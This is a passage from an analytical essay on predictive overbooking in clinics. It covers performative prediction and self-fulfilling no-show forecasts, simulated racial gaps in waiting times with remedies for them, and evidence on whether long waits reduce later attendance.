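The average squared error is lowest, at 0.149, when the forecast is θ = 0.05. The patient then misses 16.25% of visits, so the performatively optimal forecast is less than a third of the true rate. The stable forecast of 20% matches the true rate it produces but has a higher error, 0.160. A yes-or-no outcome is hardest to predict when its probability is 50%. The low forecast spares the patient most of the double-booking, so she misses fewer visits and her attendance is easier to predict. This lowers the error by more than understating her risk raises it.

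Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use a calculation like this one to separate two ways of lowering the error. Learning means fitting the data that the current model produces, and steering means changing that data so that a lower error is possible. Suppose the clinic considers switching from the stable forecast of 20% to 5%. On its current records, in which the patient misses 20% of visits, the new forecast would have an error of 0.1825, which is higher than that of the 20% forecast. But once the clinic deployed the new forecast, the patient would miss fewer visits, and this steering effect would lower the error by 0.034. Ordinary retraining fits only the current records, so it would never arrive at the 5% forecast.

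The most accurate forecast can be worse for the patient than the stable one. Take a patient who would miss 60% of visits without double-booking, with the same coefficient of 0.25. Her stable forecast is 80%, but her performatively optimal forecast is 95%, and under it she misses about 84% of visits. The higher forecast is more accurate because it leads her to miss more visits, which makes her behaviour easier to predict. In Perdomo and colleagues' example of a biased coin whose bias moves towards the forecast, the best forecast also exaggerates the bias.

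When the loop is weak, the stable and optimal forecasts are close together. Perdomo and colleagues proved that they differ by at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how much the loss can change when the outcome changes. L is 1 for squared error on yes-or-no outcomes, so the limit for the first patient is 25 points, and the actual difference is 15. With a sensitivity of 0.07, the limit would be only seven points. When the loop is strong, a stable model can be far from optimal, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic (2024), in *Introduction to Performative Prediction*, give an example in which retraining leads straight to a stable forecast of 50% for everyone, although every other forecast the model could make would have a lower performative risk.

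### Identical patients with different stable forecasts

In the examples so far, a patient's no-show rate changes gradually with her forecast. Many clinics would use a cut-off instead. Suppose a clinic double-books everyone whose forecast is above 20%, and that patients miss 15% of later visits if they aren't double-booked and 25% if they are.

Two patients are alike except that the second missed her first visit because her bus broke down. The clinic trained its predictor on a mix of patients, in which those who had missed a visit were usually more likely to miss another. The predictor therefore gives the first patient a 15% chance of missing a visit and the second 22%. The clinic double-books the second patient, who from then on misses 25% of her visits, and retraining raises her forecast to 25%. The first patient is not double-booked and misses 15%. Both forecasts are now correct, and more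 retraining will not change them.

Other forecasts would have been just as stable. If the clinic had started both patients at 15%, both would have stayed there, and the same is true of 25%. It could even have started with 25% for the patient who kept her first visit and 15% for the one who missed it, and its records would have matched those forecasts too. The optimal forecast is 15% for both, but retraining can't find it because the clinic has no records of how the second patient behaves in a slot of her own.

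In practice, the second patient's forecast would sometimes fall by chance. If the forecast were just the share of visits missed, she would need to keep four visits in a row after missing the first to bring it down to 20%. A double-booked patient has a 32% chance of doing this, against 52% for a patient with a slot to herself, so double-booking makes a high forecast harder to escape.

This example violates the convergence condition. Moving a forecast from 20% to 20.1% raises the no-show rate by ten percentage points, so the sensitivity is at least 100. Perdomo and colleagues' theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a single stable forecast, or even that one exists.

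If a clinic offers help only to patients above a cut-off, its forecasts may never settle. Suppose it phones every patient with a no-show forecast above 20%, and that patients miss 15% of visits if it phones them and 25% if it doesn't. A patient with a 25% forecast gets calls and misses 15%. Retraining lowers her forecast to 15%, the calls stop, and she goes back to missing 25%. Her forecast alternates between 15% and 25% for as long as the clinic keeps retraining. Perdomo and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which the forecast swings between 0 and 1. A manager who checked the records while she was missing 15% of visits might conclude that she no longer needed the calls. The clinic could avoid this cycle by recording which patients it phoned and including that in the model.

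### Why accuracy and calibration miss the loop

The forecasts are perfectly calibrated at every stable point in these examples, as they were for the hundred patients like Ruth. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never contradict it.

The AUC can be misleading. In the cut-off example all patients are alike, so no model could have had an AUC above 0.5 before the clinic double-booked anyone. If half the patients end up with forecasts of 25% and the other half with 15%, the AUC is 0.58, and all of the predictor's apparent skill comes from the clinic's double-booking.

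van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when this happens in medicine. In their setting, doctors use a forecast to decide whom to treat, one yes-or-no characteristic separates the patients, and the old policy was to treat either everybody or nobody. A model is self-fulfilling, by their definition, if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if some group of patients does worse than before. They proved that a model can be both. In their hypothetical example, a hospital reserves palliative radiotherapy for cancer patients with long expected survival, which means those with slow-growing tumours. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would have benefited. Those patients die sooner, as the model forecast, and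 its AUC goes up.

In predictive overbooking, the shared slot plays the role of the treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues showed that a model used to choose high-risk patients for treatment is certain to be self-fulfilling if the treatment harms everyone who gets it. They thought such harm unlikely in medicine, because most treatments have shown a benefit in trials before doctors use them. Clinics double-book for the sake of the schedule, and don't have to show that it benefits patients first. If shared slots lower later attendance, the case they considered unlikely is the normal one for a clinic that overbooks by forecast.

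They also described the opposite problem, in which a policy helps patients but the AUC falls. The table compares both problems for an invented clinic with equal numbers of low-risk and high-risk patients.

| What the clinic does with high forecasts | No-show rate, low-risk patients | No-show rate, high-risk patients | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 30% | 0.66 |
| Double-books those patients | 10% | 40% | 0.70 |
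| Offers them help | 10% | 15% | 0.56 |

A manager who kept whichever policy gave the better AUC would keep the double-booking and drop the help.

Calibration is a little more informative, but only for a short time. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, then acting on it changed no outcomes, either because it left decisions as they were or because the decisions it changed made no difference. If a clinic's well-calibrated predictor becomes miscalibrated after deployment, that is therefore a possible sign of the loop. In the first example, the forecast is 15% and the patient misses 18.75% of appointments. For the second group, the figures are 22.5% and 28.1%. But clinics usually fix a miscalibrated model by retraining it, which removes the sign. The error for the first patient falls to under one percentage point after one retraining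 and to about a quarter of a point after two. Even the original error could have another cause, such as a change in the bus timetable.

Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, make a related argument about public services. In one example, an employment service has too few training places. If caseworkers deny places to the people with the worst forecasts, those people stay unemployed and the forecasts look accurate. Zezulka and Genin had found in Swiss records that high-risk workers were less likely to get the most effective courses, although they stood to gain most from them. They consider self-fulfilling forecasts of high risk more insidious than self-negating forecasts of low risk. If a hospital sends home pneumonia patients whom a model rates as low-risk and many die, the doctors will at least find out that the model was wrong.

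Zezulka and Genin attribute the problem to an ambiguity in the forecast. "High risk" can mean that something bad will probably happen unless somebody steps in, or that it will probably happen whatever anyone does. A receptionist could read Ruth's 25% forecast either way. Zezulka and Genin recommend forecasting what would happen under each possible decision. In the cut-off example, both patients would then have the same two forecasts, 15% in a slot of their own and 25% in a shared one, and the clinic could see that the difference came from the slot. To estimate these forecasts, the clinic needs to know how similar patients fare in both kinds of slot, which it lacks the data to determine if it always double-books patients with high forecasts.

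### Patients with few other clinics

How much a forecast can change depends on who makes it. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure for firms that use algorithms, such as video platforms:

P = the largest value, over all actions f open to the firm, of the average of E[dist(z, z_f)]

Here z is a participant's current data, z_f is what the data would be if the firm took action f, dist is the distance between them, and the average is over all participants. For a clinic, the distance could be the change in a patient's no-show probability. If the clinic in the cut-off example had not yet double-booked anybody, the action with the largest effect would be to double-book everybody. That would raise every patient's no-show rate by ten percentage points, so the clinic's performative power over attendance would be 0.10. The effect of any single action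 gives a lower bound on P, so a clinic could find one without trying every action.

Performative power also limits what a firm can gain by steering. Hardt and colleagues proved that a firm with little power can do hardly any better than ordinary learning from its data. In their model of a market, where people adjust their data to get a better score from a firm's predictor, a monopoly has the most power. A firm has less power when people have alternatives, and two firms with interchangeable services have none. A firm that can personalise its decisions has more power than one that can't.

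Predictive overbooking is personalised, and many patients of a safety-net hospital have nowhere else to go, so on this theory such a hospital should have a lot of performative power. The results carry over only loosely, however, because patients don't know their forecasts and so can't adjust to them. It is also unclear whether dependence on one hospital lowers attendance. A patient with no other clinic may wait an hour and still come back because she needs the care, so the clinic has great power over her time but little over her attendance. Another patient in the same position may give up on treatment. A patient with a choice of clinics may leave after one bad visit, and if she never books again, she won't be recorded as a no-show. An estimate of performative power based on no-shows alone would miss the clinic's effect on both the first patient and the last.

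### What the theory assumes and leaves out

The convergence theorem requires outcomes to respond smoothly to forecasts. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of work on people who adapt to algorithms, notes that performative prediction assumes this smoothness, whereas other approaches start from what people want. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that when such approaches model people as perfectly rational, they predict sharp jumps in behaviour that researchers often don't find. In a clinic, the scheduling rule would cause the jump, whatever the patients were like. Double-booking by lottery, with odds that rose gradually with the forecast chance of a no-show, would make the response smoother.

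Some recent results don't require smoothness. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a proof by Perdomo that a stable solution exists under very mild assumptions when a forecast affects only the outcome it is about, a case they call outcome performativity. Predictive overbooking doesn't fit that case well. Outcome performativity requires that one person's outcome doesn't depend on another person's forecast, and Kehrenberg and colleagues note that this fails when people compete for limited resources. In a shared slot, one patient's wait depends on who else the clinic put there. If the clinic double-books the fifth of patients with the highest forecasts, a patient can even be double-booked because someone else's forecast fell. Outcome performativity also requires that the inputs stay the same, but a missed visit changes the attendance history from which the model makes its next forecast. Modeling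 the loop in clinics therefore requires the more general theory, with a memory of earlier rounds, whose guarantees again depend on a smooth response.

Finding the optimal model is harder still, because the clinic must know how patients would respond to models it has never used. Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic describe two approaches. The clinic could deploy many models and compare the results, which is slow. It could also assume a mathematical form for the response and fit that to its data, which is quicker but unreliable if the assumed form is wrong. Trying out a model may take an afternoon on a website, but a clinic would have to wait months for the next appointments, and some patients would have bad visits because of the experiment.

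The theory also offers little guidance on whether the outcome is good for anyone. Performative risk counts forecasting errors, but not the care a patient misses or the time she spends in the waiting room, unless the loss includes them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), another survey, covers methods that adjust retraining to protect under-represented groups from a poorly fitting model. In the first example, both groups' forecasts fit perfectly at the stable point, so such a method would leave the wider gap unchanged.

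A clinic could instead aim for fewer missed visits. The best forecast for the first patient would then be zero, because it keeps her out of shared slots, where she misses only 15% of visits. But that forecast is inaccurate and serves as an instruction to keep her out of shared slots, which the clinic could give openly. Zezulka and Genin object to disguising such instructions as forecasts. They imagine caseworkers who notice that the risk scores have shifted, stop trusting them and make their own adjustments, which defeats the purpose. Receptionists would probably do the same if they saw patients with a 0% forecast miss visits.

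The field is still mostly theory. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no real-world dataset that records how data change as an organisation deploys one model after another. They cite two studies with real data on outcome performativity, but neither dataset is public. Most experiments take an ordinary dataset, often on credit scoring, and add an invented rule for how people react. The coefficient of 0.25 in the examples above is invented in the same way, and replacing it with a measured value would require evidence on what patients do after a bad visit.

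## Simulations on clinic records: who waits longer

In the session with patients a to e, the lowest-cost schedules gave the longest waits to the patients more likely to miss their appointments. Samorani and colleagues calculated how large this effect would be for a real clinic's patients and whether it would fall more heavily on one racial group. Their study was published online in 2021 and in print in 2022, and won its journal's best-paper award in 2023. It concerns the first two links of the loop, in which the forecast decides the slot and the slot makes the visit worse.

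### The clinic, the predictor and the optimiser

The records covered about 40,000 appointments at a large outpatient clinic on the US East Coast, according to Jercich's Healthcare IT News report *Study*. Healthcare Brew's *Black patients wait longer to see their doc when this scheduling algorithm* (2023) reports that about 60% of the clinic's patients were white, 30% were Black and 10% belonged to other groups. Black patients at this specialty clinic had higher no-show probabilities than its other patients.

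The standard method has two steps. A no-show predictor estimates each patient's chance of attending, then an optimiser (software that searches for the schedule with the lowest schedule cost) assigns patients to slots. Two of the researchers, Samorani and Harris, had already described such a system in detail in *The Impact of Probabilistic Classifiers on Appointment Scheduling with No-Shows* (2019), using records from a different clinic. The records covered 108,515 primary care appointments, of which patients missed 11.7%. The researchers compared six types of model on four-fifths of the records and kept the rest for testing.

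Some models produce a score that ranks patients by risk but is not a probability. Samorani and Harris converted these scores to probabilities with Platt's method, which fits a logistic regression to past scores and outcomes. They then compared the models by AUC and by Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, for which lower is better. AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple rules, ranked patients slightly better than logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.760 against 0.751. But its probabilities were less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.1006 against 0.0930. That was only slightly better than forecasting 11.7% for every patient, which would have scored 0.1032.

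An optimiser needs accurate probabilities because it calculates how often both patients in a shared slot will come. In Samorani and Harris's preliminary results, lowering the Brier score from 0.20 to 0.19 could cut the cost of the schedule by about 15%.

Their optimiser takes a list of requests for a session with fewer slots than patients. It decides yes or no on every pairing of patient and slot, and picks the combination with the lowest expected cost (a stochastic mixed-integer program). The 2019 cost covered waiting and overtime, and the later study added the clinician's idle time. Using individual no-show probabilities produced better schedules than using the clinic's average for everyone or sorting patients into two risk classes.

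### A 30% longer wait, computed from records

Under the standard method, Black patients at the specialty clinic would wait about 30% longer than non-Black patients. Samorani and colleagues computed schedules for the clinic's patients and calculated this figure from the waits those schedules would produce, not from measured waits.

Coverage of the study has blurred this point. Healthcare Brew wrote that an algorithm "used by a large specialty clinic" made Black patients wait up to 30% longer. INFORMS's *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021), a press release from the journal's publisher, presents 30% longer waits at doctors' offices as something researchers had already observed.

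Because the waits are computed, researchers can put the same patients through several scheduling methods and be sure that any difference comes from the method. But the waits are only as realistic as the model of the session. In Samorani and Harris's model, the clinician sees one patient per slot, so a delay lasts until somebody fails to come. Real clinicians hurry when they run late, and receptionists move people around, which could make the true gap smaller. The gap could also be larger, for instance if patients with long journeys often arrive late and lose their turn.

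*Association of Simulated Patient Race/Ethnicity With Scheduling of Primary Care Appointments* cites evidence that, in practice, Black and Hispanic patients wait longer on average than white patients at doctors' offices and in emergency departments. This doesn't confirm the 30% figure. As Samorani and Harris noted in 2019, most outpatient clinics did not use individual no-show forecasts in scheduling, so most of the observed gap probably has other causes. Scheduling staff may contribute, because they often choose which times to offer a caller and can pick up signals of race from a name or voice.

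### When a racial gap appears

Samorani and colleagues also showed mathematically that, under the standard method, a higher no-show risk in one racial group is enough to produce a disparity. This holds even if the model does not use race as an input, the forecasts are perfectly accurate, and the optimiser treats patients with the same forecast alike.

A simplified calculation shows what the size of the gap depends on. Suppose that likelier no-shows wait H minutes on average if they attend, and other patients wait L minutes. If a share q of a group's attending patients are likelier no-shows, the group's average wait is

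L + q × (H − L)

and the gap between Black and non-Black patients is

(q for Black patients − q for non-Black patients) × (H − L)

The gap between the racial groups is zero if both have the same mix of forecasts, or if likelier no-shows wait as long as other patients. In the five-patient session, likelier no-shows waited 9.6 minutes (H) and the others waited 3.2 (L). With those waits, a 30% gap would arise if, for example, 54% of the Black patients who attended and 30% of the other attendees were likelier no-shows. The average waits would then be 6.7 and 5.1 minutes. This gap is much smaller than the threefold difference between H and L because each racial group contains both kinds of patient.

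### Four remedies

Samorani and colleagues tested several ways of closing the gap. Shanklin and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the original study, later compared four of these methods with the standard one. The last column of the table shows how much higher each method's schedule cost was than the standard method's.

| Method | What changes | Extra wait for Black patients | Loss of schedule quality |
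|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | About 30% | None |
| No individual forecasts | Every patient gets the clinic's average attendance rate | None | 14% |
| No socio-economic inputs | The predictor ignores postcode, marital status, employment and similar facts | 10% | 4% |
| Race-unaware objective | The optimiser minimises the waits of the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Race-aware objective | The optimiser minimises the waits of the racial group expected to wait longest | Not significant | 1% |

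Dropping the individual forecasts is the only one of these remedies that removes the first link of the loop, in which a patient's forecast decides their slot. It is also the least efficient, and equal waits may not help the patients who were waiting longest. If the clinic in the five-patient example kept the second slot as the shared one but placed its patients at random, c, d and e would wait 10.3 minutes on average, slightly longer than before. Waits would be nearly equal only because the reliable patients, a and b, would wait 8.5 minutes instead of 3.2. Total waiting would rise from 23.1 to 33.8 minutes, because the two patients in the shared slot would often both come.

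Removing the socio-economic inputs leaves a third of the gap, because the predictor still uses patients' past no-shows, which correlate with race. Suppose that half the patients in one group and a quarter in another have no reliable transport, and that patients miss 30% of visits without it and 10% with it. After five visits, about 62% of the first group and 52% of the second have at least one no-show on record. Even if the clinic deletes transport from its data, a model that uses attendance history still gives the first group higher forecasts. A longer record is a better proxy for the deleted input.

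This remedy also does little to break the loop. If a long wait leads a patient to miss her next visit, that no-show is added to her attendance history, which the model still uses. Deleting the history as well would make the model much less accurate, since past attendance is usually among its strongest inputs.

The race-unaware objective keeps the same forecasts but has the optimiser minimise the wait of whoever is expected to wait longest, regardless of race. This helps Black patients indirectly, because they are overrepresented in the worst slots. But once the longest expected waits are as short as possible, the objective does nothing more to narrow the gap between the two groups' average waits.

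### Why the race-aware schedule costs so little

The most direct remedy also has the lowest cost, probably because a session has many schedules with almost the same cost. The Black Women's Health Imperative, whose president, Linda Goler Blount, was one of the researchers, quotes Samorani as saying that the method is "very good at quickly finding these near-optimal schedules" (BWHI, 2019).

The five-patient session has several such ties. Suppose that a, c and d are Black and that b and e are not. The clinic can book a at 9:00 and b at 10:30, or the other way round. Both have a 90% chance of attending, so the schedule cost is the same either way.

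| Order of patients | Average wait, Black patients | Average wait, non-Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| a; d and e; c; b | 5.7 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| b; d and e; c; a | 8.4 minutes | 3.6 minutes |

These orders score equally under the standard method. The first is better under the race-aware objective, because the group that waits longest waits 7.5 minutes, compared with 8.4 minutes in the second.

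Ties like this exist only if the forecasts of the two groups overlap. If c, d and e were all Black and a and b were not, no swap could help without some loss. The clinic could spare c, d and e any wait by booking them in the first three slots and a and b together in the last, but the clinician's expected idle time would then rise from 17.8 to 36.3 minutes and overtime from 5.8 to 24.3. The 1% loss therefore depends on one clinic's mix of patients, and it would probably be larger at a clinic where race and attendance were more closely linked.

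A small loss for the clinic can also come with a larger loss for some patients. The press release raised the concern that patients who usually attend would lose out, and Harris replied that the method was "a rare win-win-win situation". But suppose that three patients in ten are Black, and that Black patients wait 13 minutes under the standard schedule while others wait ten. The average wait is then 10.9 minutes. If the race-aware schedule keeps that average but makes everyone wait equally long, Black patients wait about two minutes less and the others almost a minute more. That extra wait may be fair, but non-Black patients can avoid it only if total waiting falls.

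### The case for changing the optimiser

Shanklin and colleagues drew a general lesson from these results, which they call decoupling. Many systems described as a single AI consist of a predictor and an optimiser, and designers can change one without changing the other. Efforts to make such systems fairer tend to focus on the predictor. Shanklin and colleagues think people overlook the optimiser because it is often trivial. In hiring, for example, it may just pick the candidates with the highest scores.

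When the forecasts are accurate, their advice is to keep the predictor and change the optimiser, because weakening the predictor discards information that the schedule needs. The specialty clinic results support this, since the race-aware optimiser did better there on both measures than the predictor without socio-economic inputs. When the forecasts are poor, their advice is to start with the predictor. The Texas clinics where Epic's first version had an AUC of 0.58 would then have reason to fix or replace the predictor before trying a fairer objective.

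The loop complicates this advice, because a clinic's own scheduling can make its forecasts more accurate. A clinic that left its predictor alone because it was accurate would leave that effect in place.

Shanklin and colleagues also describe rules that limit which schedules the optimiser can choose. For instance, if 30% of patients are Black, it might consider only schedules that give Black patients at least 20% of the good slots. A version without race would reserve at least 20% of the good slots for the third of patients with the highest no-show forecasts. The comparison of remedies does not include either rule, so their trade-offs are unknown. The second rule deserves a trial because it would put some high-risk patients in slots that the standard method would rarely give them.

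### Should the schedule depend on race?

Shanklin and colleagues defend race-aware scheduling against the objection that it brings back the racial classification many people hoped software would avoid. They argue that ignoring race does not make a system neutral, because it leaves the effects of past discrimination in the data and hides them. Their strongest evidence is the comparison of remedies, in which neither remedy that kept individual forecasts and ignored race got rid of the disparity.

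This reply rests on the moral premise, stated by Samorani and colleagues, that it is wrong "to punish black patients if they are predicted to have a lower show rate", because the obstacles that keep those patients away come from historical discrimination. Shanklin and colleagues add that the standard schedules harm Black patients, fail to promote their well-being and treat them unequally without justification. A clinic manager might answer that nobody intends a punishment and that the software only reduces everyone's total waiting time. On the researchers' premise, the intention makes no difference, because the patient still waits longer due to circumstances she did not choose.

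But the premise does not settle whether patients should be grouped by race. Harris's own example of an obstacle is transport, and a white patient without a car can also end up in a shared slot. A race-aware objective does not help him. If the wrong is disadvantaging people for obstacles outside their control, the clinic should protect everyone who faces them, which suggests grouping patients by income or transport. Race is the right category if the wrong is adding to a racial inequality in health care, even if some of the patients who benefit face no particular obstacle.

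In an interview about the paper by Samorani and colleagues, Harris says that a clinic could use the method to compare waits by any demographic or socio-economic factor, and gives the example of a "sex-aware" schedule. She also expects resistance. Some patients may question the need for change, others may take offence that the bias occurred at all, and the clinic would have to win back their trust.

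Shanklin and colleagues do not claim that one remedy is best everywhere, and they note that the law on using race varies by country and sector. Their view that race-aware methods can reduce disparities has some support from outside scheduling. *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health*, a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, found 17 studies of 18 health care algorithms, four of which used race or ethnicity as an input. According to Patient Safety Learning's (2023) summary, disparities fell when designers deliberately included race to correct a known inequality, as in kidney transplant allocation. Other algorithms left disparities unchanged or worsened them. Most of this evidence came from modelling, so it has the same weakness as the 30% figure.

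### Later work on fair schedules

*Equitable Appointment Scheduling at a Healthcare Clinic* (Chambers, Dada and colleagues, 2023) also finds that schedules can be made fairer with little loss of efficiency, but its method does not involve race. The model limits how long any patient should expect to wait. It tracks the probability of each possible delay through the session and uses these probabilities, along with the types of treatment already booked, to decide how much time to leave before the next patient. Compared with a traditional cost-minimising schedule, the longest waits fell by 40% to 50% and the average wait also fell, while the session grew by only 1% to 2%. Fixed intervals between patients, which many clinics use, performed badly.

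This result is not necessarily better for race-unaware methods than the 4% loss in Samorani and colleagues' study, because Chambers and colleagues measured session length, while Samorani and colleagues measured waiting, idle time and overtime together. The remedies also differ. Adding time between appointments shortens waits for everyone, whereas a new objective mostly changes who waits. A clinic with no spare time could more easily adopt a new objective.

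Researchers who build predictors have mostly checked whether the forecasts are fair. Agovi and colleagues measured AUC and calibration separately by race and ethnicity at the Texas clinics. This check is useful because a model that overestimated one group's no-shows would send too many patients from that group to shared slots. But a predictor that is equally accurate for every group can still produce a gap in waits if the groups attend at different rates.

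Some newer tools would make the standard method easier to adopt without addressing who waits. *Bringing Precision to Pediatric Care* describes a children's no-show predictor intended for "strategic double booking". Its AUC was 0.90 with all its inputs and 0.88 with only the five most useful, so a clinic could run it with little data. Amalina and An's scheduler likewise has no term in its reward for how the burden falls on different groups. None of these later studies calculated waits by race on a second clinic's records, so the 30% figure still comes from one clinic.

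### What a longer wait would do to attendance

Samorani suggested in the early abstract that long waits may lead to more no-shows, and BWHI added in its 2019 announcement that those no-shows could lead to even more overbooking. The published paper's abstract leaves this idea out. The researchers could not test it because their schedules used a fixed chance of attending for each patient, which a long wait could not change.

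The simplified calculation gives a rough estimate of the third link's effect. In the five-patient session every wait is either zero or 30 minutes, so average waits of 6.7 and 5.1 minutes mean that about 22% of Black patients and 17% of the others wait for half an hour. If, as assumed earlier, such a wait makes a patient ten percentage points more likely to miss the next appointment, the difference in waits would widen the gap between the groups' no-show rates by about half a point, which would be hard to detect in one clinic's records. The earlier estimate, which compared patients more likely to miss appointments with the other patients, was about two points.

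A race-aware schedule need not change this. When only a and b swapped places, the Black patients' average wait fell from 8.4 minutes to 5.7 because a, who nearly always attends, moved to the front of the session. Patients c and d waited exactly as long as before. A clinic could close its racial gap this way while the patients with the highest no-show forecasts kept the same slots and waits. If the third link is real, those waits would still make them more likely to miss their next visit.

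## Patient records and surveys: does a worse visit lower later attendance?

The estimates so far have assumed that a 30-minute wait makes a patient ten percentage points more likely to miss her next appointment. That figure is invented, and the loop depends on it. If patients come back as reliably after a long wait or a hurried visit as after a good one, predictive overbooking may still treat some of them unfairly, but it doesn't make its own forecasts come true. Surveys, blood donation records and appointment data give some idea of how much a worse visit could lower later attendance.

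### What patients say after a long wait

Camacho, Anderson and colleagues (2006), in *The Relationship between Patient's Perceived Waiting Time and Office-Based Practice Satisfaction*, surveyed patients at 18 clinics of a North Carolina medical centre immediately after their visits. In the 2,444 cases they analysed, patients reported waiting 21 minutes on average, and 83% were willing to return. Each extra minute of waiting was associated with 2% lower odds of being willing to return, after adjustment for factors including the patient's age, the convenience of the visit and the clinician's empathy. Over 30 extra minutes, that would lower willingness from 83% to about 73%. This happens to equal the ten-point drop assumed earlier, but the survey measured only patients' stated willingness to return.

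A patient who is unwilling to return may not book again, may book and cancel in good time, or may book and not come. Only the last is a no-show that raises her next forecast. In a survey by NRC Health, a company that measures patient experience, 33% of people agreed that they would choose a new provider after one overlong wait, and 63% if the waits were consistently too long (*Insight of the Month*, 2021). Patients who switched would stop appearing in the clinic's data.

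The results of other surveys mostly match those of the North Carolina one. *Do Waiting Times in Dental Offices Affect Patient Satisfaction* (2016) compared patients at a dental school clinic whose provider ran early (65 patients), on time (283) or late (32). The late group gave the most negative answers to every question, and the study concluded that long waits reduce patients' intention to return. Patients don't choose whether their provider runs late, so this comparison is fairer than most, though the late group was small. *The impact of unacceptable wait time on health care patients' attitudes* (2005) surveyed 200 patients and also found that waits affected how likely they said they were to return. Patients' response to an unacceptable wait was related to their income.

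Two surveys from 2026 cover settings where waits can be much longer or patients come for different reasons. Dev, Singh and Singh (2026), in *Outpatient Waiting Time and Its Association With Patient Satisfaction*, questioned 400 outpatients at a teaching hospital in Ranchi, India, 58% of whom reported waiting more than three hours. Patients who waited longer were less willing to revisit. The association was strong (Cramér's V of 0.56, where 0 is no association and 1 is a perfect one), but it was not adjusted for other factors, although the analysis of satisfaction was. *Is wait a hard word for the patient?* (2026), on fever clinics in several Chinese provinces, reports fewer decisions to revisit among patients who waited over 30 minutes. Its patients had respiratory infections and no reason to come back once they recovered, so their decisions are a poor guide to whether patients miss booked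 appointments.

Even patients' attitudes don't always worsen with longer waits. Chu, Westbrook and colleagues (2019) note in *The psychology of the wait time experience* that earlier studies show no consistent correlation between long waits and a worse overall experience. Becker's Spine Review reports that at an orthopaedic clinic with an average wait of 27 minutes, patients who waited longer were less satisfied but just as likely to recommend the practice. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, a survey of 324 outpatients in China, found that neither satisfaction nor trust in the physician varied significantly with the wait.

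### Recorded waits and recorded returns

The best evidence on what people do after a long wait comes from blood donors. Craig, Garbarino and colleagues (2014), in *Waiting To Give*, surveyed donors at four centres in the Sydney area in July 2009, matched their answers to the blood service's records, and followed them for 44 months. The service had logged when each donor registered and when the needle went in, so the wait times did not depend on memory. Australia has only one blood service, so donors who went to another centre would still appear in the data.

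The main analysis covered 776 donors, who had waited 43 minutes on average. A donor who waited 20 minutes longer than average was 14% less likely to return on any given day after becoming eligible to donate again. Most eventually returned, and the main effect was delay. About 16% had not returned when the follow-up ended. If the 14% reduction applied throughout, 20 extra minutes would raise that share to roughly 21%. Craig and colleagues estimated the loss at 14% of donations a year, and the later published version of *Waiting To Give* estimates it at 10%.

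The donor study is stronger evidence that long waits cause late returns than any of the patient surveys, because most of the variation in waits seems to have been due to chance. Regular donors might have learned to come at quiet times, which would link short waits to frequent donation even if waits had no effect. Craig and colleagues checked for this and found no relation between how often people donated and how long they waited at the times they chose.

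The donors' survey answers only partly predicted whether they returned. An extra 20 minutes of waiting lowered the proportion who were completely certain they would donate again within six months by six percentage points, so intention and behaviour moved in the same direction. But the wait lowered satisfaction among both men and women, and only the men took longer to return. Their daily chance of returning fell by 21%, while the women's didn't change significantly. Craig and colleagues also mention an earlier survey in which donors said that health services would encourage them to give blood and lottery tickets would not. When other researchers offered both, the lottery tickets worked and free cholesterol tests did not.

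Donors give up their time for someone else's benefit, so a long wait may put them off more easily than it would a patient who needs treatment. A donor returning three weeks later than she otherwise would have is also a different outcome from a missed appointment, since a patient who took three weeks longer to rebook would not count as a no-show.

No published study appears to have matched each clinic patient's recorded wait to whether that patient kept the next appointment, or to have followed up patients whom a clinic had double-booked. Clinics that log when patients arrive and when the clinician sees them already have the waits, and their appointment books show who was double-booked and who kept the next appointment.

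### Shorter visits

There is a study of recorded attendance after hurried visits. *Longer Appointment Duration Reduces Future Missed Appointments in Safety-Net Clinics* used records from 14 family practice clinics in Texas to test whether the length of one appointment predicted a no-show at the next. Across the two most recent consecutive appointments of 28,090 patients, each extra 15 minutes in the first was associated with 10% lower odds of missing the second (odds ratio 0.90, 95% confidence interval 0.88 to 0.92).

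That is a small effect for a large change, since the average appointment in these data lasted only about 14 minutes. If a patient would miss 20% of her appointments after a 20-minute visit, the Texas estimate implies that she would miss about 21% after a ten-minute visit. Race and insurance mattered more. Black patients had 49% higher odds of missing the next appointment than white patients. Compared with privately insured patients, the odds were 47% higher for uninsured patients and 66% higher for patients on Medicaid, the US public programme for people on low incomes.

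The study also used the wrong measure for testing the loop, which was the scheduled length of the visit. Its discussion refers to physicians spending more time with patients, but the records don't show how long anyone spent. Ruth, whose shared slot left her with ten minutes instead of twenty, would count in the Texas data as having had a 20-minute visit. Scheduled length mostly reflects what the clinic expected the patient to need, and patients with more complicated problems may be more eager to return. The researchers had no diagnoses, so they used the number of recent visits as a stand-in for health.

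Survey results suggest that a long wait followed by a short visit, which shared slots can produce, could be worse than either alone. In North Carolina, each ten minutes of waiting lowered patients' rating of the clinician, out of 10, by 0.1 points if the visit lasted more than five minutes and by 0.3 points if it was shorter. New patients may also react more strongly. Their odds of being willing to return were about half those of other patients, however long they waited, and in the dental study, patients whose first visit started late thought worst of their provider. New patients also have the shortest records, so a single no-show raises their next forecast the most.

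### Earlier dates

In the backlog model, the earlier appointments made possible by overbooking counteract the loop only if lead time itself causes no-shows. Jad and colleagues found several studies that linked longer lead times to more missed appointments, and one in which patients were more likely to keep same-day appointments.

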